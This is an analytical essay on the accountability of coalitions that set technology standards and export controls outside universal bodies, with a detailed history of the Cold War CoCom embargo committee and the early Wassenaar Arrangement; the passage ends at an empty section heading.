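# Accountability of coalitions that set technology standards or trade rules outside universal bodies

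## Coalitions, universal bodies and accountability

Many of the rules that govern technology and trade come from small groups of states or companies rather than from organisations in which every state has a seat. These groups, or coalitions, set rules among their own members and limit entry by choice, criteria or interest. Some coalitions write technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Others agree on export controls, under which a firm needs a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. These rules usually also affect non-members. A manufacturer that had no part in a standard still has to build to it if it wants to sell, and a laboratory may lose a supplier because of a list that foreign officials drew up in a closed meeting. The problem of accountability is whether those outsiders can demand an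 explanation and do anything about a bad one.

The alternative to a coalition is a universal body, which any state may join. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865 as a union for telegraph networks and became a specialised agency of the United Nations in 1947. It has 193 member states and about 900 companies, universities and other organisations, which have taken a formal part in its decisions since the 1990s, according to Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. Most of the work happens in study groups, where experts typically spend about two years on a standard, and delegates have remarked that companies increasingly write the standards. Only states choose the top officials. In November 2026 they re-elected the secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham, in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin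 for second term as secretary-general*.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees the treaties on trade between nations. States join after accession talks, and members account for 98 per cent of world trade, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Adhering to the WTO Technical Barriers to Trade Principles*. A member that believes another has broken the rules can take the dispute to a panel.

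### Why states and firms go elsewhere

Bodies with many members are slow to reach agreement. *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order* (Dee, 2024) summarises the usual explanations. A bigger group is harder to organise and offers each member less, and a single government can block any decision that needs consensus. For example, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, try to agree on a common document at periodic conferences. Between 1995 and 2022 they succeeded twice, in 2000 and 2010. Russia blocked the attempt in August 2022.

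Powerful states have a further motive, since in a small group they can steer the outcome and no majority can commit them to obligations they dislike. Sometimes the aim is to exclude a rival. CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War, restricted exports to the Soviet Union and its allies, so admitting the Soviet Union would have defeated its purpose.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an example from export control. The United States promoted it in 1975, with Soviet cooperation, to close a gap through which nuclear technology could reach new states. Working outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the founders include suppliers that had not joined it. Members agree on guidelines for nuclear sales, which each government applies at its own discretion under its own law. Dee reports that states outside the group complain that it imposes requirements on them that they had no part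 in making.

Motives are harder to separate in standards work. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese network operators and the Chinese industry ministry asked the ITU to study a "New IP", a replacement for the protocols that carry internet traffic. Britain, the European Union and its member states objected. They saw no evidence that existing arrangements had failed, and they wanted such work to stay with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). European and North American companies are very active in this standards body, as they are in 3GPP, the partnership behind mobile phone standards. The objectors argued that the IETF is more open, because industry, civil society and academics can all take part in it, while governments run the ITU. Wouters suspects that Western dominance in rule-making was also at stake. The ITU also suited Chinese firms, because many governments in Africa, the Middle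 East and Asia adopt its standards as policy.

Both sides had a point about openness. A body can be open to any engineer and still give a poor country's government less of a voice than it would have as one of 193 members of a universal body. Where such work belongs is still disputed. Governments agreed in November 2026 that the ITU should advance standards for artificial intelligence (AI), but its role in running the internet remained unsettled, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

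Filer, in *The Era of Tech Minilaterals is Here. Will they prove effective?*, credits small technology groupings with flexibility and room for experiment, but finds that many have no secretariat or common budget. A former official of one told Filer that "when leaders change we could just disappear". An outsider with a grievance against such a group may have no office to send it to. In AI, hundreds of frameworks and sets of principles already exist, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant ones.

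### What accountability consists of

The definition that best suits these cases comes from the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), they write that accountability means some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. A description of any such relation must therefore specify who answers to whom, by what standard, with what information and under what sanction. A trade minister, for instance, answers to parliament by the standard of the export-control statute, with an annual licensing report as the information and dismissal as the sanction. Keohane's earlier article, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), emphasizes information and sanction. A parliament that can dismiss the minister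 but never sees the licences cannot judge whether the minister has met the standard.

The definition excludes some restraints on power. A state that retaliates against a neighbour's tariff is not holding it to account if the neighbour had accepted no prior obligation. Vetoes are also excluded because they prevent decisions, whereas accountability works after the fact (although the prospect of a sanction may deter abuse beforehand). Excluding vetoes matters for coalitions because a dissenting member is often the only check on them. Grant and Keohane argue that in informal networks of officials, such as securities regulators from different countries, members with different interests can restrain one another, but that without this diversity, collusion against outsiders is more likely. A coalition of like-minded members can act quickly, but its main internal check is therefore weaker.

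Who has the right to judge is a harder question, and Grant and Keohane set out two models for answering it. In the delegation model, power is legitimate because someone granted it for a purpose, so those who hold it answer to those who granted it. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect, because nobody knows or cares about a person's interests as well as that person does. Under the delegation model, the World Bank should answer to the governments that created and fund it, above all the large contributors, while under the participation model it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change.

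The delegation and participation models seldom conflict within a democracy, because voters both confer power and live under the resulting laws. But they can lead to opposite conclusions when a decision affects people in another country. Suppose three democracies make nearly all the world's supply of a certain laboratory centrifuge, and their trade ministers agree to license every sale abroad. Each minister acts under a statute that parliament passed. Committees read the licensing figures, a court strikes down one restriction that exceeded the law, and at the next election voters remove a minister who handled the matter badly. Meanwhile, a vaccine maker in a fourth country has waited two years for a centrifuge. It had no notice of the rule or chance to comment, no court will hear it, and its government was not at the meeting. The coalition is fully accountable under the delegation model, but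 under the participation model it is not accountable to the vaccine maker at all.

More democracy in the three exporting countries would not help, because voters there might reward the ministers for keeping centrifuges at home. Grant and Keohane warn that institutions that make a government responsive to its citizens can work against everyone else. It is therefore useful to distinguish a coalition's internal accountability, to its members and their parliaments, courts and publics, from its external accountability, to the people and states outside it that its decisions affect.

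External accountability is hard to limit. If being affected were enough to earn a say, anyone who buys petrol could demand a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Whether coalitions owe outsiders anything remains in dispute. Grant and Keohane accept that no global public exists that could decide who gets a say, but they look for narrower forms of accountability. "Those affected" might mean only those subject to a particular rule, and participation might mean a right to notice and written comment, but not a vote.

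They also count seven mechanisms that already hold power-wielders in world politics accountable. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mostly on delegation, in which a superior, a supervising state, a funder or a court can impose penalties. Market, peer and reputational accountability involve looser participation by customers and investors, by similar organisations, or by a diffuse public. Powerful democratic states are consistently subject only to peer and reputational accountability from outside their borders. Reputational accountability works only if people know what the state has done, so secrecy disables the one mechanism that a weak outsider can usually use.

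Grant and Keohane conclude that universal and other multilateral organisations are in general more accountable than the networks, firms and powerful states that critics tend to spare. If they are right, a government that takes a decision out of such a body removes it from the closest supervision available. They rely more on analysis of institutions than on measurement. The only scores they cite come from a 2003 rating of 18 organisations by the One World Trust, a research charity. The rating found no significant difference between multilateral bodies, firms and campaign groups, and it did not cover coalitions of states.

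### Four questions to put to a coalition

How open a coalition is to outsiders depends on who may join, who is heard before it decides, who can see its decisions, and who can overturn them. These questions overlap with the parts of accountability but do not match them one for one.

An outsider that joins a coalition becomes one of the members to whom it answers. Any state can join the ITU. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits states that apply and meet its conditions, so a country that exports reactors has a realistic chance of joining, while one that only buys them has little. Accountability also depends on whether outsiders can see the drafts, the decision and the reasons for it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group meets in confidence because its members believe that frank discussion makes consensus easier.

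Being heard comes before the decision, so under a strict definition it is participation rather than accountability. It is included here because commenting on a draft is the most that many outsiders can hope for. Its value depends on whether anyone has a duty to consider the comment. The strongest sanction is overturning a decision, and the power to do so may lie with a court, a parliament, a trade panel or an appeal body within the coalition. Where members agree on guidelines but each decides alone, as the nuclear suppliers do, there may be no collective decision to challenge. A buyer can then only use the procedures of the government that refused the licence, if they are open to foreigners.

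The four questions leave open how to judge the answers. International trade law provides a benchmark for technical standards, but it makes a large exception for anything that touches security.

### The six principles for international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) obliges governments to base their product regulations on international standards, but gives them some latitude over which standard they choose and how they use it. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, trace the friction this combination has caused among members. A regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A coalition whose specification counts as "international" can therefore influence the regulations of countries that never joined it.

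In 2000 the committee of WTO members that looks after the agreement adopted six principles for the making of such standards. The full text is in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

- Transparency: early public notice of a new standard, adequate time for written comments, a duty to take those comments into account, and prompt publication of the result.
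- Openness: membership open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage from the proposal of new work to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: no privilege for a particular supplier, country or region, and procedures that try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards that respond to regulatory and market needs in various countries and do not distort the global market.
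- Coherence: no duplication of the work of other international standards bodies.
- Development dimension: practical help for developing countries, so that the process does not exclude them in fact while admitting them on paper.

These principles directly cover who may join a standards body, who can see its work and whose views are heard, but they do so unevenly. Information about work programmes and proposals should reach interested parties throughout the WTO's membership, but only members of the standards body have the right to obtain the draft text on request. The principles don't cover how a standard can be overturned. They put indirect pressure on standards bodies, because a body that ignores them may lose international status for its standards, and governments would then lose the advantage they gain by following those standards.

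Weiss (2016) concludes that the process makes a standard international, not the name of the body that wrote it. The argument was published by ASTM, a private American standards organisation. Such organisations have an obvious interest in it, but it fits the wording of the decision, which names no approved bodies. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, consider the principles arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. They examined 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had adopted them.

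### The security exception

Export controls would often be hard to reconcile with ordinary trade rules, which restrict bans and discrimination between trading partners. Governments defend them under Article XXI of *The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade* (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that is now part of WTO law. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) permits any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, arms, or goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. A government can therefore invoke Article XXI both to refuse an outsider's request for the grounds for a control and to defend the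 control if the outsider challenges it.

The scope of the exception depends largely on how the words "which it considers" are read. The United States reads them as leaving the judgement to each government, and has told a WTO panel that national security is a political matter unsuited to review in dispute settlement. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), which quotes this statement, argues instead that state practice does not make the exception entirely self-judging. The first dispute it surveys was over American export measures in 1949, the year Western governments set up CoCom. Recent WTO panels have left governments wide discretion over what their security requires, but have decided for themselves whether one of the listed situations exists.

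That is more review than the American reading allows, and the WTO is one of the few places where strong states have accepted any outside judge. In 2005, Grant and Keohane called it a rare attempt to formalise legal accountability over sovereign states. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. From then on, a government that lost before a panel could stall the ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

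## CoCom: the Western embargo committee, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the group in which the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to communist countries during the Cold War. It met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its decisions determined which Western machines a Soviet factory could legally buy, deprived Western manufacturers of orders, and led to pressure on neutral countries to apply rules they had not helped to make. Yet it was not based on a treaty, and it kept its proceedings secret.

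The most detailed account written while CoCom operated is *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress. The OTA drew on testimony to Congress, academic research, and interviews with officials and business people in several member countries. It warned that secrecy made even the committee's daily operations hard to describe.

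### An agreement without a treaty

In early 1949 American officials were pressing Britain to restrict exports of the 161 items on an American list. Britain had its own list, which covered 101 of those items, and wanted to discuss a common approach with other governments before acting, according to a telegram published by the State Department (1949). Once the United States, Britain and France had agreed on the general direction, they opened secret talks with other European governments, several of which doubted that an embargo would be legal. The framework was complete by November 1949, though the OTA doubted that anyone had ever written it down. Most likely the members had promised one another to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously. They had no legal duty to attend meetings or carry out decisions.

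CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain followed in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality, though Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally. A ministerial Consultative Group was supposed to set policy, but it soon stopped meeting and left the work to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists.

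At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its imports from and exports to eastern Europe totalled about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, an American law, any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc would lose its aid unless the president found that ending it would harm American security. No president ever cut off aid under the act. The US Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether successive administrations had preferred to avoid a quarrel.

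By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade had risen to about $2.5 billion, so the allies had less to lose by refusing. CoCom still lasted almost four more decades. West German, French and Japanese officials told the OTA that they would restrict military exports to communist countries even without CoCom. The list also gave Japan a convenient excuse when the Soviet Union or China asked for goods that Japan did not want to sell.

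### Lists and reviews

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list and the atomic energy list caused little argument. Most of the committee's work arose from the third, the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The industrial list had three grades of control. Members agreed not to sell top-grade items to communist countries without the committee's permission. They could sell middle-grade items up to a fixed quantity. They could sell lowest-grade items freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to the committee.

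Every few years the members revised the lists. For the 1979 review, governments had to propose additions and deletions at least four months in advance, and others could answer with counterproposals. Delegates then worked through the proposals in two rounds. The first produced a draft, which took effect after 60 days if everyone accepted it. The committee considered further revisions only if two countries backed them. American companies had a voice in this process through technical committees that advised their government, but foreign buyers had none.

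The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the fighting ended, it shrank to 170 by August 1954, and in March 1976 it had 149. The OTA took these figures from two academics, Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, who pieced them together from published national lists, private interviews and other sources. One item could cover a single machine or a whole class of them, so a shorter list did not always mean a narrower embargo.

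All decisions had to be unanimous, so the most permissive member could block additions to the list and the strictest could block removals. In a review in the late 1950s, the members deleted five items and added five that the United States had proposed, but could not agree on five others, all in electronics, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

In the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), an expert panel recommended relaxing the unanimity rule for removing items from the control list. It argued that a single objection could force the other members to officially keep controls they no longer believed in, which they might then enforce carelessly.

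### Exceptions, deadlines and overrides

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for a one-time exception. For example, a West German company with a Polish customer for a listed computer would apply to its own government, which would submit the request to the committee if it supported the sale. The other governments studied the request at home and gave their views at one of the weekly meetings in Paris, where a single objection could stop the sale.

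The rules called for an answer to each request within 18 days. If there was none, the committee automatically postponed the case for two weeks, and after that the requesting government could extend the postponement week by week. The United States missed the deadline most often. US officials from five departments reviewed each request, with advice from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and passed it up through as many as two higher levels if they disagreed. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the American delegation in Paris often could not explain the delays. Some US export control officials did not know the deadline existed.

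If the committee blocked a sale, a government could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest" exception. A State Department official told the US Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years. More often, they kept awkward cases out of the committee. Britain, for example, dealt directly with the other governments when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

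The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Computers made up more than half of the 1977 total. In the early years exceptions had mainly served the allies, because the U.S. president could more easily justify continuing aid under the Battle Act if the committee had approved a sale. By the 1970s the United States, which led the world in computers, submitted more requests than any other member.

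### Equal vetoes, unequal results

The OTA's figures for 1977 make it possible to compare what happened to American requests with what happened to everyone else's:

| Outcome in 1977 | American requests | Other members' requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 358 | 478 | 836 |
| Refused | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Withdrawn | 5 | 39 | 44 |
| Still pending | 55 | 121 | 176 |
| Total | 418 | 669 | 1,087 |

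(The OTA gives the American total as 419, one more than the sum of its parts.) The committee approved 86 per cent of American requests and 71 per cent of the others. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals. From 1974 to 1977 the committee refused 101 requests, none of them American, although the United States had submitted 42 per cent of all requests. If refusals had been in proportion to requests, about 43 would have been American.

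Every member could veto a request for an exception to the embargo. A veto left the embargo in place, so it was most useful to a government that wanted few exceptions. The United States favoured a strict embargo and could enforce it by vetoing requests. Its allies wanted more trade, so they had little reason to block an American sale.

Domestic screening probably also explains part of the gap. The United States judged its own exporters by the same criteria as foreign ones, and it may have rejected weak American applications before they reached Paris. Many Europeans suspected that the United States held up their sales to help its own companies. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none. It did hear a related suspicion about smaller members, whose governments often asked industry advisers to evaluate other countries' requests. Even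 with the confidential details removed, the requests could give those advisers' firms valuable commercial information.

Refusals alone understate American influence. In 1976, governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million the committee approved. Only $1 million of the withdrawn total was American. The OTA gives no reasons for the withdrawals, but a government that expected an objection had good reason to withdraw its request before it was formally refused. The figures also omit any sale that a firm or government gave up without submitting a request.

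They also omit bargains made elsewhere. In July 1954 American and British ministers agreed between themselves on reductions to the list. They planned to consult again on the timing just before the Consultative Group met, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*. After President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, discussed trade controls in 1956, American diplomats briefed the other members on the talks, according to the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It proposed this in NATO because it knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO decision.

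Sometimes even well-placed people did not know what the committee had decided. In January 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a West German plan to build a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. In March 1976 the West German government announced that the project would not go ahead, ostensibly because of a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin. When the OTA asked German officials and business people whether CoCom had ever approved the plant, they gave conflicting answers.

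### ChinCom and the British Parliament

A dispute over China in 1957 shows how a member could escape a deadlock. During the Korean War the United States wanted a separate organisation to control trade with the Far East. Britain, France and Canada refused, according to the State Department's *Brief Résumé of the Five Country Meeting on Export Security Controls*, and the governments instead set up a China Committee, or ChinCom, within the existing structure. Its controls were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. The gap, which officials called the China differential, widened in 1954 because the members shortened the Soviet list, according to a State Department official (Kalijarvi 1957).

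Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed for change, largely under pressure from their own traders. These four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected in principle to treating China differently from the Soviet bloc, according to a CIA analysis.

Criticism in the House of Commons came from both sides. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told members in January 1957 that Britain could relax the controls only in consultation with its allies. On 16 May the government declined to promise that it would inform the House of changes to the embargo before accepting them. Four days later Frank Allaun, a Labour member, asked for an official paper on the controls and suggested that it would show the American Congress deciding British export policy. The minister, Commander Noble, answered that the government had published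 the lists in 1951 and 1954 but that the procedures were confidential. When another member asked whether the United States was alone in opposing relaxation, Noble replied that the meetings were confidential too, according to Hansard.

On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. According to Hansard, he expected most other member countries to follow. ChinCom ceased to operate as a separate body that year. Members of Parliament had pressed ministers without learning who had argued for what in Paris. Nobody in the process had any duty to hear Chinese buyers, who gained from the change only because British exporters also wanted it.

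### Would publicity have ended CoCom?

CoCom never published its industrial list, but outsiders could work out most of it because some members issued national lists that were almost identical to it. The American list distinguished the items that all members controlled from those that only the United States controlled, so a reader could identify the shared items. The committee's decisions were harder to discover. Members published nothing about their debates in list reviews, and exporters struggled to find out what criteria the committee applied to their requests. Some papers stayed secret even after the committee was dissolved. COCOM's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1959), a chairman's report, became public only in 2000, when the CIA released its copy.

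Officials defended this secrecy as necessary. German officials told the OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly. They added that if national parliaments had to ratify it, governments would have to discuss and justify the embargo in public, which would make it less effective. European officials said Italy was even more reluctant than France to admit its membership. The Italian Communist Party had won almost a third of the vote in the previous general election.

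CoCom survived some of the kinds of openness that the argument covers. Britain published its control lists and discussed the committee in Parliament. Every year the State Department told Congress the products, destinations and values of allied sales of embargoed goods. The controls attracted far more attention in the 1980s. In 1986 the European Parliament suggested that the European Court of Justice might be asked whether CoCom's rules were compatible with the European Community's founding treaty. In 1987 a scandal over submarine propellers put export controls on front pages across the United States. No member left during the decade, and two countries joined.

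CoCom never published its decisions. The National Academies panel proposed that members release information on approved and refused cases after perhaps six months, with commercially useful details removed. The panel found a great deal of interest in the idea abroad.

No member's parliament ever voted on a CoCom treaty, so we don't know whether one would have approved it. The closest parallel is South Korea, a non-member that signed a control agreement with the United States in 1987. Its parliament ratified the agreement in 1989, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). But South Korea faced a communist enemy across its border, so its vote is a poor guide to how French or Italian deputies would have voted.

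The German officials may therefore have been right about a treaty, at least in the 1970s, but the record does not support a broader claim that publicity would have ended CoCom. Their argument also challenges the view that the committee was accountable through its members' democratic institutions. If parliaments would have rejected the embargo after an open debate, secrecy protected governments from the bodies that were supposed to supervise them.

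### American licences and the pipeline quarrel

CoCom's members also disagreed about controls the United States applied on its own. Under American law, the Commerce Department kept its authority over American goods and technology after they left the country. A French company that bought an American component under licence needed a second American licence to resell it abroad. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that none of the other sixteen members imposed such re-export controls.

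Allied officials complained that American licensing was slow and depended too much on politics. In July 1978 President Carter stopped Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, but he reversed the decision in April 1979. By then Sperry-Univac was losing the contract, which eventually went to a French company. In every country it visited, the National Academies panel heard strong objections to the re-export rules. It also found that foreign companies often ignored them, especially when a product contained little American technology.

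The worst quarrel concerned a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to western Europe. European companies had signed contracts to build it when the Polish government declared martial law in 1981. The United States proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list, but its allies resisted. It also imposed its own sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and in 1982 it extended these sanctions to European firms. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. European governments told their companies to ignore the American ban and honour their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

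The allies could block a new CoCom control by withholding their agreement, but this veto did not cover controls that the United States imposed alone. They defied the pipeline sanctions, but defiance was much riskier for a small country that depended on American technology than for Britain or France.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

In 1981 a Soviet importer, working through KGB agents and trading companies, approached the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine for equipment that could shape submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused such requests before but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, agreed this time after learning that French firms were already selling similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, helped calibrate Toshiba Machine's equipment.

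The paperwork concealed what the two companies were selling. Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that were not on the CoCom lists, and Norway's trade ministry recorded the Norwegian part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, according to Galeev and Sastry. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984. The equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which used it to make quieter propellers that let Soviet submarines escape detection by NATO's sensors.

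The sale became public in 1987. On 1 July nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). Investigators found that Kongsberg had worked with machine-tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s, and inquiries in those countries uncovered further offences. Toshiba dismissed executives and apologised in newspaper advertisements. A Japanese court fined the company $15,000, against annual revenue of $17 billion.

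CoCom could not punish anyone, because enforcement was left to national law. Congress imposed the heavier penalties in a 1988 trade act, which barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling their products in the United States for three years. It also barred both firms and Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba Corporation, from doing business with the US government for the same period, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (2023). Bown notes that lawmakers softened the sanctions because the US military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile.

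The act also let the United States penalise foreign companies for future breaches of CoCom's rules and sue them for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. By one estimate, that cost was $8 billion in the Toshiba case. Bown points out that more severe penalties for breaking a control would make an ally less willing to agree to new controls.

Galeev and Sastry write that no other evasion of the controls provoked a strong policy response from Washington. They think this response was severe partly because the sale was so shameless and partly because Americans were anxious about Japanese competition. The punishment made two companies answer for helping to arm the Soviet Union. But the United States acted as investigator, judge and injured party, and it chose which offenders to pursue.

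### Reform and dissolution

CoCom was already changing by the time of the scandal. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the members stopped granting it exceptions for items under the general embargo. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. Over the next few years they improved the committee's staffing and premises, recruited military advisers, and settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. In 1985 they agreed to relax controls on exports to China.

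They also tried to bring non-members into the system. A CoCom sub-committee reviewed about twenty countries and grouped them by their attitude to its aims and the quality of their controls. New Zealand was among those that shared its objectives, while Singapore, Malaysia and India were among those that did not and had few controls. The United States wanted such countries to restrict both the goods they imported from CoCom members and equivalent products they made themselves. Such countries would in effect adopt the CoCom list without a vote on its contents.

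The countries under pressure had some bargaining power, since CoCom could not deny the Soviet Union a technology it could buy elsewhere. By 1987 none had signed an agreement that came close to meeting the American criteria, and the European neutrals mostly left their own products uncontrolled. Some that cooperated obtained easier access to American goods. Switzerland and Finland, for instance, received most of the licensing privileges of CoCom members.

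The collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe then removed the reason for the embargo. In June 1990 the members agreed to replace the industrial list with a new "core list" and to treat Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia more leniently in some areas. By late 1993 they were planning a successor to CoCom. A Norwegian embassy letter, reproduced in *Pages 36-37 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), invited delegates to discuss the successor's guidelines at CoCom's Paris premises on 6 December, and the organisers planned to send all the CoCom countries a discussion paper the week before. CoCom ended in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group that included Russia, followed in 1996.

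### Did the embargo work?

Marks argues that export controls played a critical role in the Western victory in the Cold War, but adds that the Soviet Union made them easier to enforce by isolating itself from Western trade. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom worked, despite widespread smuggling. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They argue that the embargo plainly failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. They say it may have helped the West keep a technological lead, but find it hard to separate its effect from other causes.

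The available estimates leave a lot of room for disagreement. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The department had an interest in both findings, since Mountain's supported keeping the controls and its own supported tightening them.

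Soviet weaknesses explain some of the embargo's apparent success. Managers of state enterprises had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by adopting unfamiliar machines. Copying Western products also took so long that the originals were out of date by the time Soviet factories could produce the copies. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet organisations competed for the same smuggled equipment. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Olympic committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. The West could therefore have kept much of its lead even with a weaker embargo.

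According to the OTA, the pipe embargo of 1962 delayed the Soviet oil pipeline by only about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. The case shows that a target could adapt when the product was simple enough, but it is weak evidence about advanced electronics, which were harder to make and had fewer suppliers.

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for current American controls on exports to China. The first is that export controls expand over time, which makes them harder to enforce and encourages partners to defect. CoCom's history supports this only in part. The embargo list more than tripled during the Korean War, but by 1976 it was about half its wartime length, and exceptions were multiplying. Controls grew in crises and shrank when relations improved. The evidence for expansion is stronger from the late 1970s onwards, when the United States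 tried to extend controls from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them. This kind of change could widen an embargo considerably without adding many entries to the list.

Their second lesson is that a determined buyer can get around the controls. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations. The figure covers only what the Soviet Union obtained, and measuring the embargo's effect would require knowing how much more it would have bought without the embargo.

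The evidence is strongest for the third lesson, that export controls cause conflict among the countries imposing them. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never exceeded about 10 per cent of their total trade. They still argued over trade with China in 1957, steel pipe in 1962 and the gas pipeline in 1982.

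## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the controls agreed outside it

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods that should need an export licence. It began work in 1996, two years after CoCom closed, and is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators reached the outline agreement. Its members include all seventeen CoCom countries and several that CoCom had targeted, above all Russia.

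Wassenaar's founders kept CoCom's informal structure, in which there is no treaty, decisions need consensus, and each government enforces the controls under its own law. They reversed most of its other features. Wassenaar's lists are public, unlike CoCom's industrial list. Under the founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the arrangement targets no country and must not obstruct genuine civilian trade. Each government also has sole responsibility for its own licences, whereas any CoCom member could veto another's sale.

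Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland had followed CoCom's controls from outside, without a vote, and gained one in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They entered the negotiations in 1994, and Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia followed in September 1995. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, adjourned without agreement, and the 33 founding members settled the text in July.

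The United States lost the most influence, because it could no longer stop its allies' sales. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for Congress, quotes a State Department official, John Holum, who told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM". In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar the least effective of the export-control regimes. (The others are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, and the Missile Technology Control Regime.) The committee complained, among other things, that one member could sell what another had refused to sell. This gap also protected buyers outside the arrangement, because one government's refusal did not cut them off from every seller.

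### Entry, lists and reports

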